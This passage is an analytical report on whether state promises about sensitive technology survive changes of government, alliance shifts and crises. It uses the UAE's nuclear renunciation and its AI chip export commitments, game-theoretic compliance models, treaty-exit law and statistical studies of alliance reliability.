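# How well national promises about advanced technology survive political change, and what that means for access to AI chips

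## What the promises are and how a promise can fail

States that supply sensitive technology usually ask for promises in return, and some states promise to do without a technology. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has made both kinds of promise. In 2009 it renounced uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of nuclear fuel, and in exchange the United States agreed to cooperate on nuclear power. From 2024 on, the UAE and its leading AI company, G42, made a series of security commitments to obtain American AI chips. In UAE Preferred's *Ambassador Al Otaiba's Statement on U.S.-UAE Chip Export Deal*, the Emirati ambassador to Washington called the chip safeguards a new "Gold Standard", the phrase a US State Department spokesperson had used for the nuclear promise in 2010.

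The nuclear promise has lasted seventeen years. The chip commitments are less than three years old, so nobody can yet observe how they fare over decades. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reported another as recently as November. But supplier states have collected promises about reactors and fuel since the 1950s, and many of those promises have since faced a change of government, a new alliance or a war. That record is the best available guide to the chip commitments, if read with some care.

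### The technology behind the promises

Natural uranium contains about 0.72 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, typically by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, reactor-grade uranium is below 5 percent, some research reactors use up to 20 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is 90 percent. The same technology can produce all of these levels, and most of the effort comes early. A plant that has reached 20 percent has already removed nearly all the unwanted material. One kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in about 139 kilograms of natural uranium, 20 kilograms at 5 percent, 5 kilograms at 20 percent and 1.1 kilograms at 90 percent.

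A reprocessing plant chemically separates out the plutonium that forms in reactor fuel during use. The plutonium can go into new fuel or into a bomb. Neither enrichment nor reprocessing is enough to make a weapon. A state must also master other steps, such as the synchronised high explosives that set a bomb off, according to PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*. A promise not to enrich or reprocess therefore keeps a state further from a bomb than a promise only not to build one, which leaves it free to come close.

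Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) obliges every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept them. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a primer for the US Congress, points out that standard agreements leave a large gap because inspectors can monitor only the facilities and activities that the state has declared. States can voluntarily conclude an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. As of September 2026, 146 of these protocols were in force.

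An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale abroad. The United States must have a general agreement with a country before significant nuclear trade can start (a "123 agreement", after a section of the Atomic Energy Act), but the agreement doesn't guarantee any exports. Each export of nuclear material, equipment or technology still needs its own licence or other authorisation, so the supplier reassesses each time whether to trust the recipient. Chip export licences work similarly. In Associated Press' *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), Microsoft described shipments under licences that the US Commerce Department had approved two months earlier, with "stringent" safeguards attached.

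An AI chip is a processor that carries out very large numbers of calculations in parallel, which is what training and running AI models requires. The processing power it provides is called compute. Chips have no equivalent of the difference between 5 and 90 percent uranium enrichment, since the same hardware can train a medical model or a military one. Promises about chips mostly concern who may use them and where they may go. Washington's main worry has been China. *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report carried by KSL in May 2025, cited a source who described organised smuggling of AI chips to China from Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE.

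### Giving up a capability and accepting conditions on a purchase

A condition of supply covers what the supplier sends and, usually, what the recipient makes with it. US law requires several such conditions in any 123 agreement with a state that has no nuclear weapons. The recipient may not use the supplied items for any explosive or military purpose, pass them on without American consent, or enrich or reprocess the supplied material without American approval. A recipient could honour all these conditions and still build an enrichment plant of its own design and run it on its own uranium. Kerr and Nikitin note that the Atomic Energy Act does not require any country to give up enrichment.

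A renunciation pledge covers the capability itself, wherever it comes from. Under the NPT, the widest example, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them from any source. The UAE renounced enrichment and reprocessing three times. It first did so in a 2008 policy paper, described in Emirates 24/7's *Nuclear white paper released*, before it had any agreement with Washington. It repeated the promise in the 123 agreement of May 2009, and that October it banned enrichment and reprocessing facilities in its *Federal Law by Decree No. 6 of 2009* (2009).

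These three versions differ in the consequences of abandoning them. A government can replace its own policy paper and amend its own law. But if the UAE enriched uranium while the 123 agreement was in force, the United States could end cooperation and demand the return of the material and equipment it had supplied. This also makes the renunciation a condition of supply until the agreement expires in December 2039.

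The chip commitments only set conditions of supply. The UAE has agreed to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to keep US technology from being diverted, but it has not renounced any AI capability. The commitments began between companies rather than states, with an assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42 that Microsoft (2024) announced that April. The two companies drew it up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. The United States has made promises too, so either side can fail to keep its promises. At a meeting in March 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*, American officials said the UAE would keep its access to US chips as long as it could demonstrate compliance on security.

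### Three shocks and five outcomes

Promises tend to come under strain when the politics around them change, and three such changes, or political shocks, serve as tests here.

A change of government means that a new leader or party takes power in either state, whether by election, succession or coup. One such change altered American chip policy towards the UAE. The Biden administration limited sales because of Emirati ties to China, and the Trump administration signed an AI agreement with Abu Dhabi within four months of taking office. The UAE kept its nuclear promise unchanged when Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed succeeded Sheikh Khalifa, who had signed the 2009 nuclear law, but this was a mild test because power passed within one ruling family.

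A shift in alliances means that either state gains, loses or replaces a security partner. Saudi Arabia, for example, signed a nuclear agreement with the United States in July 2026 and concluded a mutual defence pact with Turkey and nuclear-armed Pakistan in August. The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) treats the pact as a move away from what Washington wanted.

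A crisis, meaning a war or a threat of similar weight, may tempt a recipient to break its promise, but it can also lead a supplier to relax its terms. In July 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that let the Emirati government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence (Federal Register, 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*). One reason it gave was the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began that February (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

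Whatever the shock, a promise can come out of it in one of five ways.

| Outcome | What happens | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Both sides go on applying the promise as written | The UAE built a nuclear power plant without seeking enrichment | PBS |
| Breached by the recipient | The recipient does what it promised not to do, openly or in secret | Iraq pursued nuclear weapons illicitly while a member of the NPT | Arms Control Association |
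| Renegotiated | Both sides agree on new terms | The United States and South Korea replaced their nuclear agreement in 2015 | Kerr and Nikitin |
| Waived by the supplier | The supplier goes ahead although the recipient does not meet the condition | A 2006 US law exempted cooperation with India from some of the usual nuclear requirements | Kerr and Nikitin |
| Ended | One side revokes supply or withdraws | The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018 although Iran was complying | Arms Control Association |

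Only one of the five is a breach by the recipient. A count of broken promises limited to cheating would omit India and Iran, where the United States took the decisive action.

A promise can also have more than one label. Congress approved a nuclear agreement with China in 1985 but barred licences until the President had certified that China would use the supplied items peacefully. Congress then suspended cooperation after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. In January 1998 President Clinton made the required certifications and waived a sanction, which allowed trade under the agreement to begin. The arrangement would be labelled ended if judged only by 1990 and waived if judged only by 1998, so the label depends on which shock is being considered.

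### Why "never broken" is a poor measure

It is tempting to rank promises by whether anyone has ever broken them. This goes wrong in at least three ways.

Some promises have never faced the situation that would test them. Saudi Arabia belongs to the NPT, and the Arms Control Association finds no evidence that it has violated the treaty. Yet in 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would "follow suit as soon as possible". Saudi Arabia's record so far is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if Iran built a weapon.

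The Emirati promise has been tested somewhat more. When the 2015 nuclear deal let Iran keep some uranium enrichment, members of the US Congress asked whether the UAE had requested release from its own restriction. Arab News' *UAE has 'right to enrich uranium'* reports that the head of the US nuclear security agency knew of no such request. The promise held, though it faced diplomatic discomfort rather than real danger.

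Other promises look unbroken because the breach is secret. Iraq and North Korea both had illicit weapons efforts that came to light only in the early 1990s. Until then, anyone counting violations would have recorded both as compliant. The discoveries showed that standard safeguards were poor at finding undeclared work, which led governments to negotiate the Additional Protocol.

It is hardest to see a promise fail when the two sides change its terms. South Korea's 2015 agreement with the United States opened a route to enriching uranium below 20 percent if a joint commission agreed, and in November 2025 the Trump administration dropped the long-standing American objection to South Korea using that route. South Korea may therefore end up enriching uranium without breaking any promise to the United States. The UAE could do something similar. The researcher Nour Eid told the German broadcaster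 DW that the Emirati agreement reserves a right to renegotiate if a neighbour obtains more flexible terms. The Saudi agreement's terms may count as more flexible, because they leave open a route to enrichment. In AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), Eid expects that agreement to enter into force in December 2026. Parts of it are in two confidential side letters, so outsiders may not be able to tell if the parties rewrite it.

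### Who makes promises, and which breaches come to light

Even a careful count of outcomes inherits two distortions from the way the record came about.

States choose which promises to make, so a high compliance rate may not mean that promises change behaviour. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with international agreements, but argued that they often do so because the agreements they sign ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Suppose that twenty states renounce uranium enrichment, that eighteen of them never wanted it, and that the other two cheat. Compliance is 90 percent, but the promise has changed nobody's behaviour.

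The UAE may have accepted a no-enrichment clause because it had little interest in enrichment. Eid thinks it wanted nuclear power more for the prestige of being the first Arab state to have it than for any military purpose. Saudi Arabia wanted the option to enrich and refused for more than a decade to sign it away. The contrast between the two therefore may not show that the clause keeps states from enriching. The clause still has value, because a state with no interest in enrichment today may acquire one later, and the clause would then make enrichment harder to pursue. But we can't tell from the UAE's good record how much of its restraint is due to the promise.

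The other distortion is that the record contains only detected breaches, and detection depends on how much inspection the promise provides for. Suppose recipients break ten of a hundred weakly inspected promises and inspectors discover three, while recipients break five of a hundred strongly inspected promises and inspectors discover all five. The strongly inspected promises would have the higher recorded failure rate, even though they fail half as often. Detection also differs between suppliers and recipients. An American waiver or revocation usually leaves a public trace, in a statute or an official notice, while a recipient that cheats tries to hide it. The record therefore tends to make suppliers look less reliable, relative to recipients, than they are.

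Looking at what happens after a shock helps with the first distortion, because a new government, or an old one that has lost its protector, may want what its predecessor was happy to give up, which tests the promise. It does not help with secret breaches, so a low failure rate is still suspect where inspection was thin. With that reservation, the record can be used to examine which features of a promise are associated with its being kept after a shock, which is a more useful question than how often states keep their word.

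## Why a promise made by one government may not hold under the next

A promise is useful only if the other side believes it, and states find it harder than companies to make believable promises. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) pointed out that one of a company's legal privileges is the "right" to be sued. Because a court can hold a company to its word, the company can borrow money and sign contracts. No court can compel a state to keep a promise not to enrich uranium, so a supplier of nuclear technology has to judge whether the state will still want to keep it years later, perhaps under different leaders.

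Schelling thought a deal needs a promise whenever one side has an incentive to cheat and the other cannot control the final act. Sales of sensitive technology fit this description because the supplier loses control of the goods once they arrive. If nobody can make the promise convincing, a deal that would benefit both sides may never happen. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who would free his prisoner if the prisoner could bind himself not to go to the police.

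### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this the commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon used it to explain why states sometimes fight even though a settlement would leave both better off. In his account, two states can understand each other's motives perfectly and still be unable to trust each other, because one of them will later have the power and the incentive to break the deal.

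Suppose that states A and B divide something worth 1 each year, and that each values next year's share at 90 percent of this year's, so owning all of it forever is worth 10. A would have a 40 percent chance of winning a war today but a 70 percent chance from next year on. War would cost B 2. An equal split forever would give each side 5. War today would give B 4 (60 percent of 10, minus the cost) and A less than 4, so both prefer the split.

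From next year, however, A can demand 90 percent, because B would do no better by fighting. The most B can expect from peace is everything this year and a tenth of the total each year afterwards, which is worth 1.9, so B attacks now. In Fearon's general form, B attacks when d × w₂ − w₁ exceeds c × (1 − d)², where w₁ and w₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, d is the weight on next year's share and c is B's cost of war. A may sincerely want to promise restraint, but B has no reason to rely on the promise.

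Technology deals raise a commitment problem because the technology supplied can itself shift the balance of power. Fearon makes the same point about territory. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. In Fearon's model, the commitment problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer causes a large jump in military strength. A supplier that can deliver in instalments and watch the recipient's behaviour between them is therefore in a better position than one that must hand over everything at once.

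In Fearon's account, states never change their minds, but real governments do. *A Winning Proposition?*, Long's study of military alliances, describes a distinction made by the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds. Some governments bluff when they sign, because they expect to lose little by breaking the alliance. Others sign in good faith, but a new regime or a change in relative power later gives them a reason to break it. Careful vetting before a deal can catch a bluffer, but it does little to guard against a successor who was not in office when the deal was made.

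### When it pays to keep a promise

Four quantities are enough to describe the recipient's choice. Let g be what it gains by breaking the promise, p the chance that someone detects the breach, q the chance that the supplier then punishes it, and S what the punishment costs the recipient. A recipient that breaks its promise gains g and loses S with a probability of p × q. It does better by keeping the promise as long as

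g < p × q × S

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recipient's gain from breaking the promise (g) is 10, the chance of detection (p) is 0.8, the chance that the supplier punishes a detected breach (q) is 0.9, and the size of the punishment (S) is 20. The expected punishment is 0.8 × 0.9 × 20 = 14.4, which is more than 10, so the recipient complies. Then a crisis makes the supplier need the recipient's help, and q falls to 0.4. The expected punishment drops to 6.4 and the recipient breaks the promise, although its own wishes and the quality of inspection have not changed. With these numbers, the recipient complies only if q is above 0.625.

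Because the terms multiply, a high value for one cannot always make up for a low value for another. With q at 0.4, even certain detection would raise the expected punishment only to 8, which is still too low. Better inspections therefore cannot make up for a supplier's unwillingness to enforce a promise.

Each political shock can tip the same recipient into breaking its promise, by a different route:

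| Situation | g | p | q | S | p × q × S | Recipient's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any shock | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 20 | 14.4 | Keep |
| Change of government: new leaders want the forbidden capability more | 16 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 20 | 14.4 | Break |
| Shift in alliances: a new partner can replace part of the supply | 10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 12 | 8.6 | Break |
| Crisis: the supplier needs the recipient's help | 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20 | 6.4 | Break |
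| Crisis: inspectors lose access | 10 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 20 | 5.4 | Break |

In practice, shocks and terms do not match up so neatly. A crisis can also raise g, as Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman implied when he said that if Iran acquired a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would too. A change of government in the supplier state can raise or lower q, because new leaders may care more or less about the condition than their predecessors did. Shocks can also make a promise easier to keep, since g falls if a rival disarms or a less ambitious leader takes over.

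Foreign states may also punish a leader for breaking a promise without punishing the next one. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* models a situation in which, if a leader cheats, foreign states refuse to cooperate until that leader leaves office. Citizens then remove the leader if they would lose less by doing so than by going without cooperation. Leaders who are easy to replace therefore risk their jobs by cheating, which lets them make deeper and more reliable promises than a dictator whom nobody can remove. Because the punishment ends when the leader leaves, a supplier has a reason to resume trade after a change of government, and perhaps to forgive too quickly.

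The size of S limits how much a supplier can ask for. Downs and colleagues modelled two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 percent, threatening to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to stop cheating. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, so the punishment has to last longer. Even a threat to suspend the deal for ever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The cheat must lose at least as much as it gained, however much harm it did to the other side. Giving up a bomb is a much bigger concession than a small tariff cut, so by this reasoning a promise to do so needs a much larger penalty behind it.

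Some scholars reject this emphasis on punishment. Downs and colleagues call them the managerial school and quote Abram and Antonia Chayes, who argued that states usually break treaties because the terms are ambiguous, the states lack the capacity to comply, or conditions change beyond their control. If so, the remedy would be consultation, technical help and openness. This explanation is plausible for a state that files its nuclear accounts late, but it poorly describes a hidden weapons programme like Iraq's.

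The rule also leaves out negotiation. A recipient that would gain by breaking its promise can first ask for better terms, and a supplier that knows it will not punish a breach has reason to grant them. A fall in q may therefore appear in the record as a renegotiation or a waiver rather than a breach.

### How power shifts after delivery

The value of S tends to change over the life of a deal. The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar change for multinational companies in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) summarises his argument. At first the company has the upper hand, because the host government wants the investment and the company can go elsewhere. Once the company has built its mine or refinery, the asset is in effect a hostage. The host then gains the upper hand and starts to impose new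 conditions, and the original bargain becomes obsolete.

The same can happen with sensitive technology. Suppose that, of the 20 points of punishment in the earlier example, 12 come from equipment that the recipient is still waiting for and 8 from fuel, spare parts and repairs. After the last delivery, the supplier can withhold only the fuel, spare parts and repairs. The expected punishment falls from 14.4 to 5.8 and the promise fails, even without a coup, a new ally or a war. A supplier can slow this decline by spreading out deliveries or by continuing to provide some essential service itself. For AI chips already in a foreign data centre, the question is likewise what the supplier can still withhold.

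Vernon's pattern has limits. Many governments now compete for foreign investment, and a host that hopes to attract new investors has reason to treat existing ones well. A country that has spent billions on reactors but cannot make its own fuel may also become more dependent on its supplier after construction than before. Whether power shifts towards the recipient depends largely on whether it can run the technology alone.

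### The supplier's threat and the supplier's promise

The recipient has to estimate q before it acts, so the threat's effect depends on whether the recipient believes it. Schelling doubted that a recipient of foreign aid would believe a threat to end the aid altogether, since this would obviously hurt both sides. He thought threats of small cuts for small misuses were more credible, because the donor can bear to carry them out and a few early cuts teach the recipient to expect more of them.

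Even graduated penalties need a baseline that others can see. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to others. But it had not fixed the basic allotments, so nobody could have checked whether a country's aid had been raised or cut, and few found the scheme plausible.

A supplier can successfully pressure a recipient that depends on it when supplies are easy to cut off. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling recounts how French troops occupied part of northern Italy in June 1945, against Allied plans, and declared that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French had no other source, and they left. Truman did not have to use force and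 could keep up the pressure with little effort.

A threat to punish breaches is weaker than it looks on paper, because the recipient can start with breaches too small to justify a response and gradually enlarge them, which Schelling calls salami tactics. Vague terms make this easier. Once a breach has happened, punishing it would also hurt both sides, so both have an interest in finding that the condition does not quite apply. This is a good explanation of why suppliers waive their own conditions.

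Schelling's remedy is to attach the penalty to something visible and leave little room for judgement, for instance by punishing people for carrying weapons instead of waiting for them to use one. A ban on enrichment plants follows this logic, since inspectors can see a plant more easily than they can judge a government's intentions. Law can also help, because a foreign partner may believe a government that says its legislature has left it no power to give way. A waiver clause that lets a president set the law aside removes much of this advantage.

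The supplier also has to make a promise of its own. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, notes that a threat changes nobody's behaviour if people expect punishment whatever they do. Schelling agrees that every threat needs a matching assurance, such as "if you stop, I won't shoot". Suppose there is a chance r that the supplier will cut off even a recipient that has kept its word. Complying then costs S with probability r, while cheating costs S with a somewhat higher probability, and only the difference deters. The condition becomes

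g < p × q × (1 − r) × S

With the original numbers, an r of 0.5 reduces 14.4 to 7.2, and the recipient cheats. The promise fails once r exceeds about 0.31. A recipient can therefore stop complying with an unreliable supplier even when the supplier watches it closely and is prepared to punish it.

Other states also notice when a government abandons a commitment. Schelling cites the Volciani, a people in Spain whom Rome asked for an alliance soon after it had let Hannibal destroy the allied town of Saguntum. They advised the Romans to look for friends where nobody had heard of Saguntum. The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while Iran was complying, which gives today's recipients a similar reason to raise their estimate of r.

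Suppliers usually want discretion over when to cut off supply, because they can't foresee every case. Schelling saw some value in unpredictability, since a state known for occasionally overreacting discourages others from probing for loopholes. But the same reputation worries a recipient that has done nothing wrong. A supplier that wants others to believe both its threat and its assurance does better with a rule to cut off supply after a defined breach and in no other case.

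### Do promises change behaviour or only record it?

All this assumes that the promise matters, which a good compliance record does not prove. Downs and colleagues illustrated this with a school district that cuts its orchestra's rehearsals by 75 percent. A school board member counts the orchestra's mistakes, finds no more than in a district without cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, not realizing that the orchestra has switched to easier music. The difficulty of the music corresponds to what they call the depth of a treaty, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

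A later debate concerned Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund, under which members refrain from certain currency restrictions. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, examined which governments accept such commitments and how well they keep them. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that governments that sign may differ from those that don't in ways researchers cannot observe directly. A treaty might then only screen for states already inclined to comply, and she found evidence of such screening.

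Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied to von Stein that a treaty can both attract governments already likely to comply and constrain governments after they join. They also challenged her statistical method and argued that selection explained little of the difference between her results and the earlier ones.

Simmons and Hopkins are right that signing a treaty may still affect states that were already willing to comply. But that possibility isn't evidence of an effect, and currency rules are very different from rules on nuclear weapons, where the gain from cheating may be far greater.

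Political shocks can show whether promises constrain states or only screen for those that already wanted to comply. If a state keeps its promise after it no longer wants to, something must be constraining it, such as a penalty, a law or the difficulty of reversing course. If promises only screen, two similar states that come under the same threat should move towards enrichment at about the same speed, even if one has renounced it.

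Long reports Alastair Smith's argument that aggressors attack the alliances they expect to fail, so the alliances that get tested include an unusual share of weak ones. Similarly, recipients probably press for concessions when they expect the supplier to yield. Promises that have come under pressure may therefore look less reliable than promises in general.

### What a new government inherits

In law, a treaty binds the state and not just the government that signed it, so a new government inherits its predecessor's treaties even if it came to power by opposing them. This rule covers only legal obligations. A new government has no treaty duty to uphold its predecessor's policy papers or public statements, and a company's assurance binds the company rather than the state.

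Agreement at the outset doesn't guarantee lasting political support. Nzelibe argues in *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (2018) that treaties resting on consensus tend to collapse, and recommends making them more politically sustainable.

A government that wants to leave an inherited treaty could argue that circumstances have changed. Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out general rules for treaties, allows this only under narrow conditions. As Helfer (2005) explains in *Exiting Treaties*, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis for the parties' consent, and the change must be unforeseen and must radically transform their obligations. A state cannot use the argument if its own breach caused the change or if the treaty establishes a boundary. An election result would normally fall far short of these conditions. Helfer quotes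 a 2004 assessment that no state had ever used the argument successfully in court.

Most modern treaties contain an exit clause, so states seldom need another way out. Leaving under such a clause is lawful and public, and usually requires only advance notice. Helfer stresses that a state that leaves this way is in a very different position from one that cheats, although leaving doesn't excuse violations committed before the exit took effect.

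Arms control treaties tend to set conditions for withdrawal. Under the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences, a party could withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and it had to tell the other party what those events were. But each party decided for itself whether such events had occurred.

States do leave multilateral treaties, though not often. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, Helfer found that at least one state had left 191, or 3.5 percent. Between 1945 and 2004 he counted 1,547 exits against 32,021 ratifications. Older treaties had lost members more often. These figures exclude bilateral treaties, which states denounce much more often. Nuclear cooperation agreements between a supplier and a recipient are bilateral, and when one side leaves a bilateral treaty, it ends for both.

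The Vienna Convention presumes that states may not leave a treaty with no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state with that right must give twelve months' notice. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) describes how the UN rejected North Korea's attempt to leave a human rights covenant in 1997. The UN's Human Rights Committee reasoned that the rights belong to the people of the territory, who do not lose them when the government changes.

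Other states have left organisations that had no exit clause and come back within a few years, as Indonesia did after quitting the United Nations in 1965.

Making an agreement easy to leave persuades more states to sign and may let them accept deeper commitments, since they can withdraw if the deal turns out badly. But it also gives their partners less reason to invest in the relationship. Under the compliance rule, a state that leaves openly is certain to be detected, but it may face a smaller penalty than one proven to have cheated. A state can also use the threat of leaving to bargain. The United States left two UN agencies in the 1970s and 1980s to press them to change, and later rejoined.

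### What later evidence can test

If this account is right, the history of nuclear, arms and chip deals should show the following patterns:

1. A change of government alone should undo fewer promises than a change in the threats a recipient faces. New leaders with the same enemies and the same supplier have much the same reasons to comply. If ordinary successions regularly end promises, the personal views of leaders matter more than the compliance rule suggests.
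2. Suppliers should waive conditions most often for the recipients they need most, especially during a war.
3. Recipients should ask for better terms once the main deliveries are complete, or once another supplier appears, unless they still rely on the original supplier for fuel, parts or service.
4. Bans on visible facilities should hold better than promises about how a recipient will use equipment it already has.
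5. New governments should tend to renegotiate or leave binding treaties openly, and should drop informal promises with less ceremony.
6. After a supplier cuts off a recipient that was complying, other recipients should look for alternatives.
7. After a shock, states that have made a renunciation pledge should move towards the forbidden capability more slowly than similar states that have not. If they move just as fast, the pledge probably only recorded what they wanted at the time.

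## Statistical studies of broken and kept commitments

Researchers have tested some of these predictions on large numbers of cases, mostly military alliances. States have signed hundreds of alliance treaties since 1815, the texts survive, and wars usually show whether allies kept their promises. Breaches of supply conditions are harder to count because recipients hide them, so the nuclear studies usually count the starts of weapons programmes instead.

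### How often allies keep their word in war

Estimates of how often states honour their alliances in wartime range from 23 to 75 percent, and much of the difference comes from how researchers counted.

The first studies of alliance reliability, in the 1980s, measured how often states joined their allies' wars. One found that they did so in 27 percent of cases and another in 23 percent, according to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. But many alliances do not require members to join every war. Some require only neutrality or consultation, and others apply only to a named enemy or region. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) took account of what each treaty required and found that states kept their commitments in 74.5 percent of cases.

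Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, then examined which states broke their alliance commitments. Using detailed data on commitments between 1816 and 1944, she again found that states had honoured about 75 percent of them. Non-democracies and major powers were more likely to break their commitments, as were states whose power or policymaking process had changed since they signed.

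The record after 1945 looks much worse. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, whose work Storm reviews, extended the count to 2003 and found that allies honoured 50 percent of their commitments overall and 41 percent of those that promised defence. Storm's case numbers imply that allies honoured 36 of 59 defence commitments before 1945 (61 percent) and 6 of 43 afterwards (14 percent). On this measure, the United States has not honoured any alliance commitment since the Second World War.

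Storm doubts that allies became so unreliable. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted only wars between states, so they left out the attacks of 11 September 2001, the only time NATO has invoked its mutual defence clause. They also counted an ally as helping only if it sent at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 in battle, which excludes arms deliveries, military bases and limited uses of force. The American record rests on five cases, two of them from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had promised to defend both countries and could not have fought for one without fighting the other.

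Storm also raises the selection problem Alastair Smith described, in which wars tend to test the weaker alliances. Only 19 percent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 faced a test, compared with 53 percent in the earlier period.

The newest estimate, from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, lies in between, with about two-thirds of alliances fulfilled in war over two centuries. They too found lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases account for that result.

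| Study | Period | What counted as keeping the promise | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two studies from the 1980s, reported by Storm | From the early 19th century to the 1960s | The ally joined the war | 27% and 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | The ally did what its treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, reported by Storm | 1816–2003 | The same, with a threshold for troops or deaths | 50% |
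| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About 200 years | The ally did what its treaty required, under updated coding rules | About 67% |

Kimball and Alatassi (2009) noted in *Previous commitments & future promises* that only 15 of the 66 alliances violated in the period they studied were violated during a war, so even a complete count of wartime violations would miss most breaches.

### Why alliances end early

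Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, covered peacetime as well. They followed 304 two-state alliances formed from 1816 to 1989 until each ended or until 2001. Of these, 105 ended in violation (34 percent) and 75 in renegotiation (25 percent). Another 47 expired on schedule, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence. The remaining 44 were still in force or had been replaced by a new alliance with the same main obligations.

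Leeds and Savun defined violation broadly, to include openly abandoning a treaty before its scheduled end as well as breaking a major provision, so their measure doesn't separate cheating from early exit. They also deferred to the members' own view of whether an alliance was still in effect. Kenya took no active part in Ethiopia's war with Somalia in 1977–78, but Leeds and Savun coded the defence pact between the two countries as continuing because Kenya and Ethiopia reaffirmed it afterwards. The equivalent in a supply relationship would be one side waiving the other's breach.

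To explain why alliances ended, the study compared each member's situation every year with its situation when it signed. It estimated how each change affected the hazard rate, which is the chance that an alliance ends in a given year if it has survived until then. It made separate estimates for violation and renegotiation, since a change that makes one more likely may not affect the other.

The effects on violation were large. The first three figures below are from the published 2007 version, as Kimball and Alatassi report them, and the rest are from the 2006 manuscript. The last column applies each effect to an invented starting risk of 4 percent a year.

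| Circumstance | Change in the risk of violation | A risk of 4% a year becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A member's military power has changed since signing | +152% | 10.1% |
| A member has formed an alliance with an outsider | +128% | 9.1% |
| A member's political institutions have changed | +77% | 7.1% |
| The treaty requires joint military work in peacetime | +102% | 8.1% |
| Democratic membership | −55% | 1.8% |
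| One major power and one minor power | −59% | 1.6% |
| The treaty also covers non-military cooperation | −62% | 1.5% |
| The treaty required ratification | No clear effect | 4% |
| The treaty has a fixed term | No clear effect | 4% |

These results partly support the expectation that a change in a state's external position undoes more promises than a change at home. A shift in power had about twice the effect of a change in institutions. But Leeds and Savun recorded a change in institutions only when a state moved at least two points on a scale of democracy or autocracy, which is a much bigger event than an ordinary election or succession. A fall in outside threats had no clear effect on violation. It made an early end of either kind more likely, though this result lost its statistical significance when Leeds and Savun changed the definition of a fall.

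Surprisingly, alliances that legislatures had ratified were no less likely to be violated than those signed by executives alone, although they were about 60 percent less likely to end in renegotiation. Ratified treaties may therefore be harder to adjust without being any harder to break. A fixed term was more useful because it raised the chance of renegotiation by 168 percent and left the chance of violation about the same.

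The main weakness is that states choose what to put in their treaties. Friendly states may be more willing to add trade or border provisions to an alliance, in which case friendship would explain both the provisions and the alliance's survival. Leeds and Savun acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the provisions from that of friendship. They also suspect that some states look for a new ally because they have already decided to leave the old one, which would exaggerate the estimated effect of outside alliances.

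### New leaders and new supporters

A revolution can end a state's promises abruptly. In 1917 the Soviet government renounced all of Russia's alliances. But in 1991, after a domestic change about as great, the Russian government promised to continue all of the Soviet Union's international agreements.

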